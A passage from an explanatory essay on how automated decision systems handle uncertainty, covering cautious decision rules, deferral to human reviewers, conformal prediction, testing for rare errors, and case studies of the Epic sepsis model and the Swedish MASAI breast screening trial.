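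The philosopher Elga used a case like this to argue that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, and that rational people should therefore have precise probabilities. He later acknowledged that one kind of rule does forbid it, though according to the encyclopedia this rule gives counterintuitive results elsewhere. A system that handles thousands of cases should be evaluated on its whole policy as well as on each decision, because precautions that look sensible one at a time can add up to an avoidable loss.

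### Whose harm did the designer treat as uncertain?

So far the loss from a visit has been exactly 1, but suppose the hospital is unsure of that too. The nurse may have to leave another patient, and nobody knows how ill that patient is, so the expected loss could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

| Rule | Visit costs exactly 1 | Visit costs between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, risk of 0.27 | Send (1 against 1.08) | Stay away, if the cost is estimated at 2 |
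| Γ-maximin | Send (1 against 2) | Stay away (3 against 2) |
| Least maximum regret | Send (0.43 against 1) | Stay away (2.43 against 1) |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Either | Either |

The two cautious rules now keep the nurse away, although the evidence about the woman hasn't changed. Guarding against the worst case protects whichever person's harm the designer has modelled as uncertain. A cautious system therefore sends the nurse if the designer treats the harm to the woman as uncertain and the harm to everyone else as fixed, and leaves the woman alone if the designer does the reverse.

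An agency could run a scheme like Robodebt on the same best-worst-case rule. If it treated the amount of public money at risk as uncertain and the harm from a wrongful demand as small and fixed, the rule would favour sending the demand. Before calling a system cautious, its developers should list what could go wrong under each available action, including harm to people who do not appear in the data.

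### Protecting the worst-off tenth

Γ-maximin guards against wrong probabilities, but it still averages over outcomes. A system that uses it may accept a well-understood risk of disaster if the average result is good. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a preprint dated October 2026, combines a credal set with a measure that focuses on the worst outcomes. One such measure, conditional value-at-risk at the 10 per cent level, is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases.

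The method starts with an ordinary trained network and compares each new case with similar cases in the network's training data, giving more weight to the most similar ones. It then builds a credal set from the distributions that explain those cases nearly as well as the best-fitting distribution. The set is large when few training cases are similar to the new one.

To choose an action $a$, the method counts only the part of each cost $c$ that exceeds a limit $v$, and minimises the worst expected excess over the credal set $\mathcal{C}$:

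$$\min_a \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; E_P\big[\max(c(a) - v,\, 0)\big]$$

The researchers choose $v$ on a separate set of cases so that the average loss in the worst tenth is as low as possible. They tested the method on a simulated triage problem with these costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

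An invented patient is either healthy or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system can send him home, treat him for flu or admit him to intensive care. The best estimate of the chance of sepsis is 10 per cent, but the evidence allows anything from 2 to 30 per cent. At the best estimate, the expected loss is 2 for sending him home and 7.4 for intensive care, so an ordinary system would send him home. The cautious method instead compares the worst expected loss above a limit, here set at 5. This excess is $0.30 \times 15 = 4.5$ for sending him home, 3.4 for treating him for flu and $0.98 \times 3 = 2.9$ for intensive care. The cautious method would therefore admit him to intensive care, which has the smallest excess.

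In the simulation, the training data contained very few septic patients from a subgroup with unusual symptoms, about 6 where there should have been 120. The method reduced the average loss in the worst tenth of cases to 6.7, from 10.2 with a standard network that minimised expected loss. Sending everyone to intensive care would have given 8. The method raised the average loss over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97.

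That rise of about a fifth is the main point of dispute. If the table already measures how bad each outcome is, the cautious system does more harm in total. Its defenders would have to argue that a missed case of sepsis should count for more than 20 points, or that sparing many people a small harm cannot make up for a disaster to one. Many people would accept the second claim, but it is a moral position that a hospital should adopt openly.

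The credal set mattered as well as the rule. Applying the same rule to a single estimated distribution, or to credal sets built from ten separately trained networks, also improved the worst tenth, but the average cost was roughly three times as high because nearly every patient went to intensive care. The new method's advantage disappeared with 30 unusual septic patients instead of 6, when the set built from ten networks did slightly better, at 6.36 against 6.49.

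A second test shows more clearly how the credal set works. A simulated car could take a short road through three hazardous squares, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, or a long detour. After $k$ observations of a square without a crash, the method keeps every crash probability $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^k \ge 0.15$$

The highest remaining value is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. A system that maximised expected reward mostly took the short road and crashed in about 27 per cent of drives. Of the two systems that guarded against the worst tenth of outcomes, the credal version never crashed, but the one that used a single estimate crashed while it had little data, because it treated a square with no recorded crash as perfectly safe.

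But even with the true crash probability, the short road earned 20.4 points on average, against 14 for the detour. That advantage depends on the designers' choice of a crash penalty of only 8 points. According to a recalculation from the published settings, a penalty of about 32 would have made the detour better on average too. The car's caution also depended on which road the data covered well. The detour looked safe only because the car had 1,000 observations of every square on it. With 20 crash-free observations of each, the same formula would have given an upper limit of 91 per cent for the probability of a crash over the detour's 25 squares.

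The researchers also tried the method on deliberately degraded medical images. In the worst cases, its losses were no higher than those of the competing methods, and its lead grew as the images got worse. They acknowledge that the results depend on how well the network represents similarity between cases. If the network represented an unusual septic patient the same way as the many healthy people in its data, the credal set would be small and wrong.

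### When the values are uncertain too

These rules require knowing how bad each outcome would be, but the doctor on the telephone was unsure how much the autonomy of the man with the infected leg should count against his health. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. The decision-maker scores every option under each moral theory and weights the scores by her credence in the theory, or how strongly she believes it.

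Suppose she gives 60 per cent credence to the view that autonomy comes first and 40 per cent to the view that health comes first. Accepting his refusal scores 10 on the autonomy view and −20 on the health view. A visit to change his mind scores −2 on the autonomy view and 5 on the health view.

$$\text{accept: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2 \qquad \text{visit: } 0.6 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 5 = 0.8$$

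By this calculation, she should visit him. But this assumes that a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, and there is no obvious way to check that. If an autonomy point were worth twice as much, accepting would score 4 and visiting −0.4, so the decision would reverse. A developer who uses this method should test different exchange rates between the theories' scales, as well as different credences.

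Another objection is that the rule ignores the spread in an option's possible scores, which arises because facts about the case are uncertain. Suppose any score below 0 is morally impermissible. One option has an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the first option has a 31 per cent chance of being impermissible and the second has a 2 per cent chance, but the rule selects the first because its average is higher.

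Similar theories widen the spread of the combined score because their scores tend to rise and fall together. If two equally credible theories each gave the first option a standard deviation of 4, the combined score would have a standard deviation of 2.8 if their scores were independent and 4 if they were perfectly correlated. The average score would be the same in both cases, but the chance of an impermissible result would rise from 24 per cent to 31 per cent.

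A defender of averaging can reply that if crossing the line is especially wrong, it should score much lower under the theories, which would reduce the option's average. This works if people can state such scores accurately. The kidney interviews suggest they often can't, so a developer should at least report the chance of crossing the line alongside the average.

### Judging a decision from each of its outcomes

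Kolker and colleagues use a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that compares options without measuring their outcomes on a common scale. In this procedure, called hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines each possible outcome and asks whether the choice would still look defensible, given what was known at the time. In one of his examples, a person can either take an apple or toss a coin to try to win a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she can still defend her choice, because she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has a reason to regret missing that chance. So she should toss the coin, and she can conclude this without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

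*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds the procedure into software that plans sequences of actions. Under a given moral theory, an outcome counts against a plan if another plan both could have led to a better outcome and was expected beforehand to do better. The software adds up the probabilities of such outcomes across the theories to get each plan's "non-acceptability", then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

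The test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, Hal has an 84 per cent chance of dying if he waits for the next delivery. If he steals, there is a 60 per cent chance that both survive, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. A utilitarian theory that counts each death as −10 gives waiting an expected value of −8.4 and stealing −5.

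In a recalculation using only the utilitarian theory, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 0. Waiting scores worse because whenever Hal dies, a plan with a better expected outcome could have led to a better result. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally with the utilitarian theory, raises the score for stealing to 1 because every outcome of stealing violates the ban. The software then recommends waiting.

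This result shows that the score reflects how likely regret is but does not reflect how bad the outcome would be. If a hundred other people were also going to die unless Hal stole the insulin, waiting would still score no more than 1, and the ban would win or tie. The method has this weakness because it avoids a common scale, so it cannot account for one violation being much worse than another.

In a longer version, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each ten-minute step without insulin.

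| Moral theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |

If the ranking puts Carla first, the software must avoid any risk to her, however small. If it puts Hal first, the software must accept any risk to her for the slightest chance of saving him. A strict ranking is easy to state, but few people would endorse it in extreme cases.

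Kolker and colleagues say the choice under equal ranking matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. Their published probabilities suggest a much closer case. Hal must survive two steps and avoid arrest to get the insulin, which has a probability of $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. Carla then has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each of the remaining 18 steps, so the plan kills her with a probability of

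$$0.128 \times (1 - 0.9^{18}) = 0.109$$

This equals the published score, and adding 0.128 for the theft gives the 0.237 in the last row. The plan therefore gives Hal about a 13 per cent chance of survival but carries an 11 per cent chance of killing Carla. Someone who saw those two figures might well hesitate. The ban also has little effect here only because Hal usually dies or is caught before he can steal anything, and that is a strange reason to treat a theft as more acceptable.

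The method's strength is that a person can inspect the arguments for and against each plan. But its running time is likely to grow exponentially with problem size, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### When to pass a case to a person

If no rule gives a convincing answer, the system can decline to decide. A reject option is a range of scores for which it defers to a person or asks for more information. Like the threshold, this range can be derived from the stakes. Suppose a doctor's review costs 0.6 and always reveals whether the woman at home would come to harm, so that the nurse goes only if needed. Deferral then has an expected cost of $0.6 + p$. That is lower than the expected cost of not visiting, $4p$, when the risk is above 0.2, and lower than the cost of a visit when the risk is below 0.4. The hospital should therefore send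 no one below 0.2, ask the doctor between 0.2 and 0.4, and send a nurse above 0.4. Real reviews are less accurate than this, which narrows the range. A higher cost also narrows it, and even with a perfectly accurate review the range disappears when the cost reaches 0.75.

A reject option based on a single probability can fail to detect that the probability is poorly known. If the hospital knows that a patient's risk is exactly 0.25, both actions are equally good on average, but if the risk could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.50, a better measurement might show that one action is clearly wrong. Maximality is a natural test for deferral because it leaves both actions open only when the evidence allows either to be better.

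A system that defers a decision to a person also needs a default for what happens until that person decides. If a patient's case waits overnight for a doctor, the patient has in effect been refused a nurse for that night. Robodebt's default was to treat a lack of response as confirmation of the debt.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular way to decide which answers a system should leave open. It gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated frequency. Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to "healthy", "flu" and "sepsis". The hospital also knows the true conditions of 99 past patients whose data it did not use to train the model.

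1. For each past patient, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the true condition from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 scores. For 90 per cent coverage, it takes the 90th lowest, which is, say, 0.8.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every condition whose score is at most 0.8, meaning every condition with a probability of at least 0.2.

If a system gives a patient a 55 per cent probability of being healthy, 15 per cent of having flu and 30 per cent of having sepsis, it outputs the set "healthy or sepsis". The hospital can then pass her to a doctor because the set contains more than one answer.

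The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Her score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of the others. This is true even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets. The credal method described above has no such guarantee, and whether it could have one is an open question, according to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*.

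The 90 per cent is an average over patients and need not apply to any one of them. In a hospital with 900 patients of a common type and 100 of a rare type, coverage could be 94 per cent for the common type and 54 per cent for the rare one:

$$\frac{900 \times 0.94 + 100 \times 0.54}{1{,}000} = 0.90$$

Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups the hospital has identified and has enough data on. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual while keeping the sets small enough to be useful.

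The guarantee also does not apply specifically to the cases that the system decides by itself. Suppose the system gives a single answer for 600 of 1,000 patients and refers the other 400 to a doctor with two or more possible answers each. If the correct answer is missing for 100 patients, all of them among the 600, the system is wrong about one in six of the patients it handles alone. A hospital that defers this way should measure the accuracy of single answers separately.

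### Who gets the benefit of deferral?

Abstaining usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups. In an invented example, a system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, and it defers whenever its confidence is low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before deferral | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
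| Cases deferred | 200, of which 80 were wrong | 100, of which 10 were wrong |
| Errors among the remaining cases | 20 of 800 | 190 of 900 |
| Error rate after deferral | 2.5 per cent | 21.1 per cent |

The gap grows from 10 to nearly 19 percentage points, and the decisions the system still makes about group B are worse than before. This happens when a model makes its mistakes about a group with high confidence. The simulated triage data could easily produce such mistakes. Among people with unusual symptoms, the training data contained about 330 healthy patients and 6 with sepsis, a rate of about 2 per cent, but the true rate in the simulated population was 27 per cent. A model that learned the lower rate would send these patients home without consulting anyone.

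Deferral also assumes that the person who receives the case will judge it independently, but doctors in the American health programme did little to correct the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the score. The study doesn't show whether the doctors trusted the score too much or lacked the time or information to correct it.

Suppose a system refers 100 doubtful cases to a doctor, and its own suggestion is wrong in 40 of them. If she judges all of them independently, she is wrong in 15. If she sees the suggestion first and adopts it without checking half the time, she can expect about 27 or 28 errors, so over-reliance removes half the benefit of asking her. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking her to record her own judgement before it shows her the suggestion. It can also measure the risk by showing the suggestion to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing the two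 groups' errors.

Reviewers also need time and authority. If Robodebt's software had sent officers one in ten of its 20,000 weekly notifications for review, they would have had 104,000 reviews a year, about five times as many as they handled before the scheme. Sending doubtful cases to staff achieves nothing if they may not overrule the system. Tin Tức TTXVN reported that staff may not overrule Australia's assessment tool for home care.

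## How much testing and field experience would be enough

An organisation that has chosen a threshold and a rule for doubtful cases still has to decide whether to rely on the system. Suppose a hospital will use a triage tool only if it makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. Nobody can prove beyond doubt that the tool meets this standard, so the hospital has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends partly on what would happen if the tool didn't meet it.

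### Worse errors, more evidence

Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much stronger evidence for the first claim, because a mistake could kill someone. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

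The main objection is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the choice to others. Jeffrey defended this view against Rudner in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956). A tester could report a 97 per cent probability that the triage tool meets its target, and the hospital could then weigh the harm. This helps because different users may rely on the same finding for decisions with different stakes.

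Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97 per cent, and so has made a value judgement anyway. But people can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. If every report required such an acceptance, that acceptance would require another, and so on without end.

Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive risk and values in science*. She argues that the consequences of error already matter when scientists choose their methods and classify their data. Her examples are studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. The tester of the triage tool similarly has to decide whether a patient with doubtful symptoms counts as a missed emergency. If the tester counts all such patients as healthy, the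 tool will look safer, and the hospital can't tell from the 97 per cent figure that this has happened.

Another philosopher, Levi, objected that scientists need only decide what to believe, and that only decisions about how to act require value judgements. Even if he was right, approving a triage tool requires value judgements because it is a decision about how to act.

### Counting decisions without a failure

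Suppose each decision has the same probability $p$ of serious error, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ decisions in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The hospital wants a tool that only just misses the target, with $p$ at 1 in 10,000, to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

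About 29,960 independent decisions without a serious error show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The probability that the tool meets this target also depends on what the hospital knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

This calculation depends on two moral judgements, the level of confidence and the tolerable error rate. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number of decisions to about 46,050. If the error were ten times as harmful, the hospital would need a rate of 1 in 100,000 to keep the expected harm the same, and the test would take about 300,000 decisions at the original confidence level.

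Someone also has to check whether each decision was right. The last column assumes 15 minutes for each check.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free decisions needed | Work for one full-time reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Two days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About five months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Over four years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | Over 400,000 years |

Exposing a bad system takes far fewer tests than showing that a system is very good. If at least 5 per cent of Robodebt's averaged debts were wrong, checking 59 randomly chosen debts against payslips would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

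A good system can also fail the test. A tool that makes a serious error once in 100,000 decisions, a tenth of the rate the hospital allows, still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one serious error during a test of 29,956 decisions. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how to treat a failure. If it allows one failure, it needs about 47,400 decisions in total for the same confidence. It can't correct the fault and continue counting, because the corrected tool is a different system.

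### Very rare failures and prior evidence

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same calculation, a direct test would take about 342,000 years of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing therefore cannot establish such low rates. Running several versions of the program side by side doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would need to show that the versions fail independently, which is just as hard to test.

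Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value as equally likely. After $n$ decisions without a failure, the chance that the next $m$ will also be free of failure is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 29,956 successes, the chance of another 29,957 in a row is exactly one half. A good record therefore supports confidence only about a future period much shorter than the record.

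To claim more, the assessor needs evidence from outside the test, such as a mathematical proof that the program follows its rules or the record of a similar system. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to include such evidence. The assessor states only the part of her prior belief that she can defend, then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

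Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the tool fails at most once in 100,000 decisions. In the worst case, that 90 per cent lies at exactly 1 in 100,000, and the other 10 per cent lies just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad tool is most likely to survive testing unnoticed. After $n$ decisions without a failure, her confidence that the tool meets the target is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

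This worst-case figure reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 decisions instead of 29,956. But if the prior evidence justified only 50 per cent confidence, the figure after 8,300 decisions would be only 68 per cent, and she would need about 32,700 to reach 95. If she could say only that the tool probably meets the target of 1 in 10,000, with no confidence that it does better, no amount of successful testing would raise the worst-case figure.

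The method thus depends on the evidence for the 90 per cent figure, since officials who trusted income averaging could also have named a high one. An independent check of every rule might justify the figure for a short program that applies clear rules, but comparable evidence for a large neural network is hard to imagine.

### When the count misleads

Checking for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take four years, which is expensive but possible, so the aviation argument alone doesn't rule out a direct test. The bigger problem is that each assumption behind the number 29,956 tends to fail in practice, and medical prediction provides good examples.

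Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospital records software, sells a model that predicts sepsis and updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At one hospital in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the median patient received 93 scores before sepsis or discharge, so 29,956 scores might come from only about 320 patients. Like repeated readings from one badly fitted sensor, scores for the same patient tend to be wrong together. A rough correction divides the number of scores by

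$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of scores per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same patient. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 29,956 scores are worth about 2,900 independent ones, which would support a claim of about 1 in 980.

A model's measured performance can also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. Such models are often judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A useless model gets 0.5 and a perfect one 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the current Epic model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. About 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct by the first method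 and 4 per cent by the second, which is the figure a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs.

The patients may also differ from those in the test. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Suppose a tool makes a serious error for 1 in 100 cancer patients and for no one else. If cancer patients make up 1 per cent of the patients in the test, the overall rate of serious errors is 1 in 10,000. In a hospital where they make up 20 per cent, it is 1 in 500.

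Sometimes the tool changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a system that scores breast X-rays from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. For cancers that appeared only after screening, the two versions performed about the same (44.5 and 45.0 per cent). The update looks like an improvement, but evidence about how patients fared with the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. An assessor could use the old record to support her prior confidence in the new version, as long as she did not count the old decisions as tests of it.

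### Errors that nobody sees

Counting errors requires knowing which decisions would have been right, and a decision can prevent anyone from finding out. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so patients with sepsis whom doctors never treated were counted as not having it.

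Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, doctors treat 800 of them, and the model flags 480 of the 800. Its measured detection rate, among treated patients, is 60 per cent. But it may have flagged none of the other 200 or all of them, so its true detection rate is between 48 and 68 per cent. Testing more patients in the same way would not narrow this range.

An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that get a patient labeled as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals installed the new model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) kept alerts from influencing the labels by storing the model's scores without showing them to doctors, but untreated sepsis still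 goes unrecorded with this method.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a case. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits.

| Definition and its main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 2.9 per cent | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 2.0 per cent | 0.85 |
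| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 1.2 per cent | 0.94 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row. A hospital could honestly report any of the three results, so before seeing them it should choose a definition that fits what it wants the model to do.

Even an agreed definition leaves some wrong labels, and a few are enough to hide a rare failure. Suppose a hospital tests a yes-or-no tool on 30,000 decisions, and 2 per cent of the reference labels are wrong. A perfect tool would disagree with about 600 labels. If a tool's real failure rate is 0.01 per cent and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, the expected number of disagreements is

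$$30{,}000 \times (0.9999 \times 0.02 + 0.0001 \times 0.98) \approx 603$$

Chance typically moves this count by about 24 in either direction, so nobody could notice the extra 3. The hospital would need millions of decisions to tell the two tools apart, even if it knew that exactly 2 per cent of the labels were wrong. If the true figure were 2.1 per cent, the extra label errors would add 30 disagreements, ten times as many as the tool's failures.

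A panel of experts could re-examine the 600 or so disagreements, which is much less work than checking all 30,000 decisions. But the panel would miss any case in which the tool and the label are wrong in the same way. A tool that learned from the same doctors' labels may well repeat their mistakes. If it repeated all of them and made no others, the test would show no errors, even though the real error rate was 2 per cent, or 200 times the target.

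Because of these problems, a claim of 1 in 10,000 is rarely credible for a decision whose correctness is a matter of expert judgement. It can be more realistic to ask whether people fare better with the system than without it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 7 per cent involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert is most likely to help.

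Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from how sepsis was labelled. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the doctor's first intervention. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

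In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

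The results varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients above the threshold had sepsis. Of the patients for whom the model gave no alert, 97 to 99 per cent did not have sepsis. But sepsis was rare, so even a tool that never raised an alert would have been right about 94 to 98 per cent of patients.

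The detection rate of 60 per cent also excludes patients who became septic within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. They made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If these patients are counted as missed, the model caught 42 to 54 per cent of all cases.

This evidence justifies replacing the first version with the second in hospitals like these four, after a local test. It doesn't justify ignoring a sick patient because the score is low. It also doesn't show that the model saves lives, which the study wasn't designed to measure. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after an alert based on the Epic model came into use. They warn that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have recorded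 more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

A randomised trial can measure what happens to patients, as the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each examination, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

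The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. This outcome avoids two of the problems with the sepsis labels. The diagnosis comes later and from outside the screening, so neither the AI system nor the radiologist who read the X-ray supplies the label. The control group also shows what happens on average without AI. The sepsis study had twice as many cases but no such comparison, because every hospital in it was using the model.

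The trial used a non-inferiority design, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be and then test whether the data rule out anything worse than that. Here the limit was a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers, and choosing that limit was a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
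| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12 per cent reduction non-significant.

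Even this large trial could not rule out an 18 per cent increase on the control group's rate of interval cancer, which would mean about one additional case for every 3,200 women. A health service that would tolerate no more than one additional case for every 10,000 women would need a much larger trial.

The increase in the share of cancers detected, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, is unlikely to be due to chance, but it needs care. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused any harm, finding them would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. With the interval cancer rate fixed at 1.76, the additional detections alone would have raised the share to

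$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.76} = 78\%$$

The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are less certain to become dangerous. Both findings are evidence, though not proof, that the AI did not mainly find harmless cancers.

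The researchers checked for harm before the final results were in. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen. An organisation can gather evidence in stages like this, extending a system to more people only after seeing the results from earlier groups.

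The trial gives a screening programme like Sweden's good reason to adopt this method, which cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent without making interval cancers much more common. The trial doesn't justify letting AI read X-rays alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also used the older of the two software versions described above, so a programme that installs the newer one should keep counting its interval cancers. A longer follow-up would be needed to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

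## How evidence is assembled into a case for trust

A hospital relies on a triage tool when its nurses act on the tool's rankings, but this reliance is justified only if the hospital has good grounds for thinking that the rankings are accurate enough for the purpose. A hospital can have the reliance without the grounds, or the grounds without the reliance. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model before an independent test showed how many patients it missed. A hospital could also have excellent evidence for a tool that its nurses ignore.

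Audits, trials and expert opinions provide good grounds for trust only when someone explains what each one supports and what would undermine it.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Many computer programs take more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. If justification requires checking every step, nobody is justified in believing the output of these programs.

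Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that conclusion. They write about computer simulations but think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if a reliable machine makes one, the next cup will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works.

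On Goldman's theory, the drinker doesn't need any evidence that the machine is reliable either. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science, where a researcher who trusts a checking method has to give reasons for trusting it. They describe four sources of such reasons:

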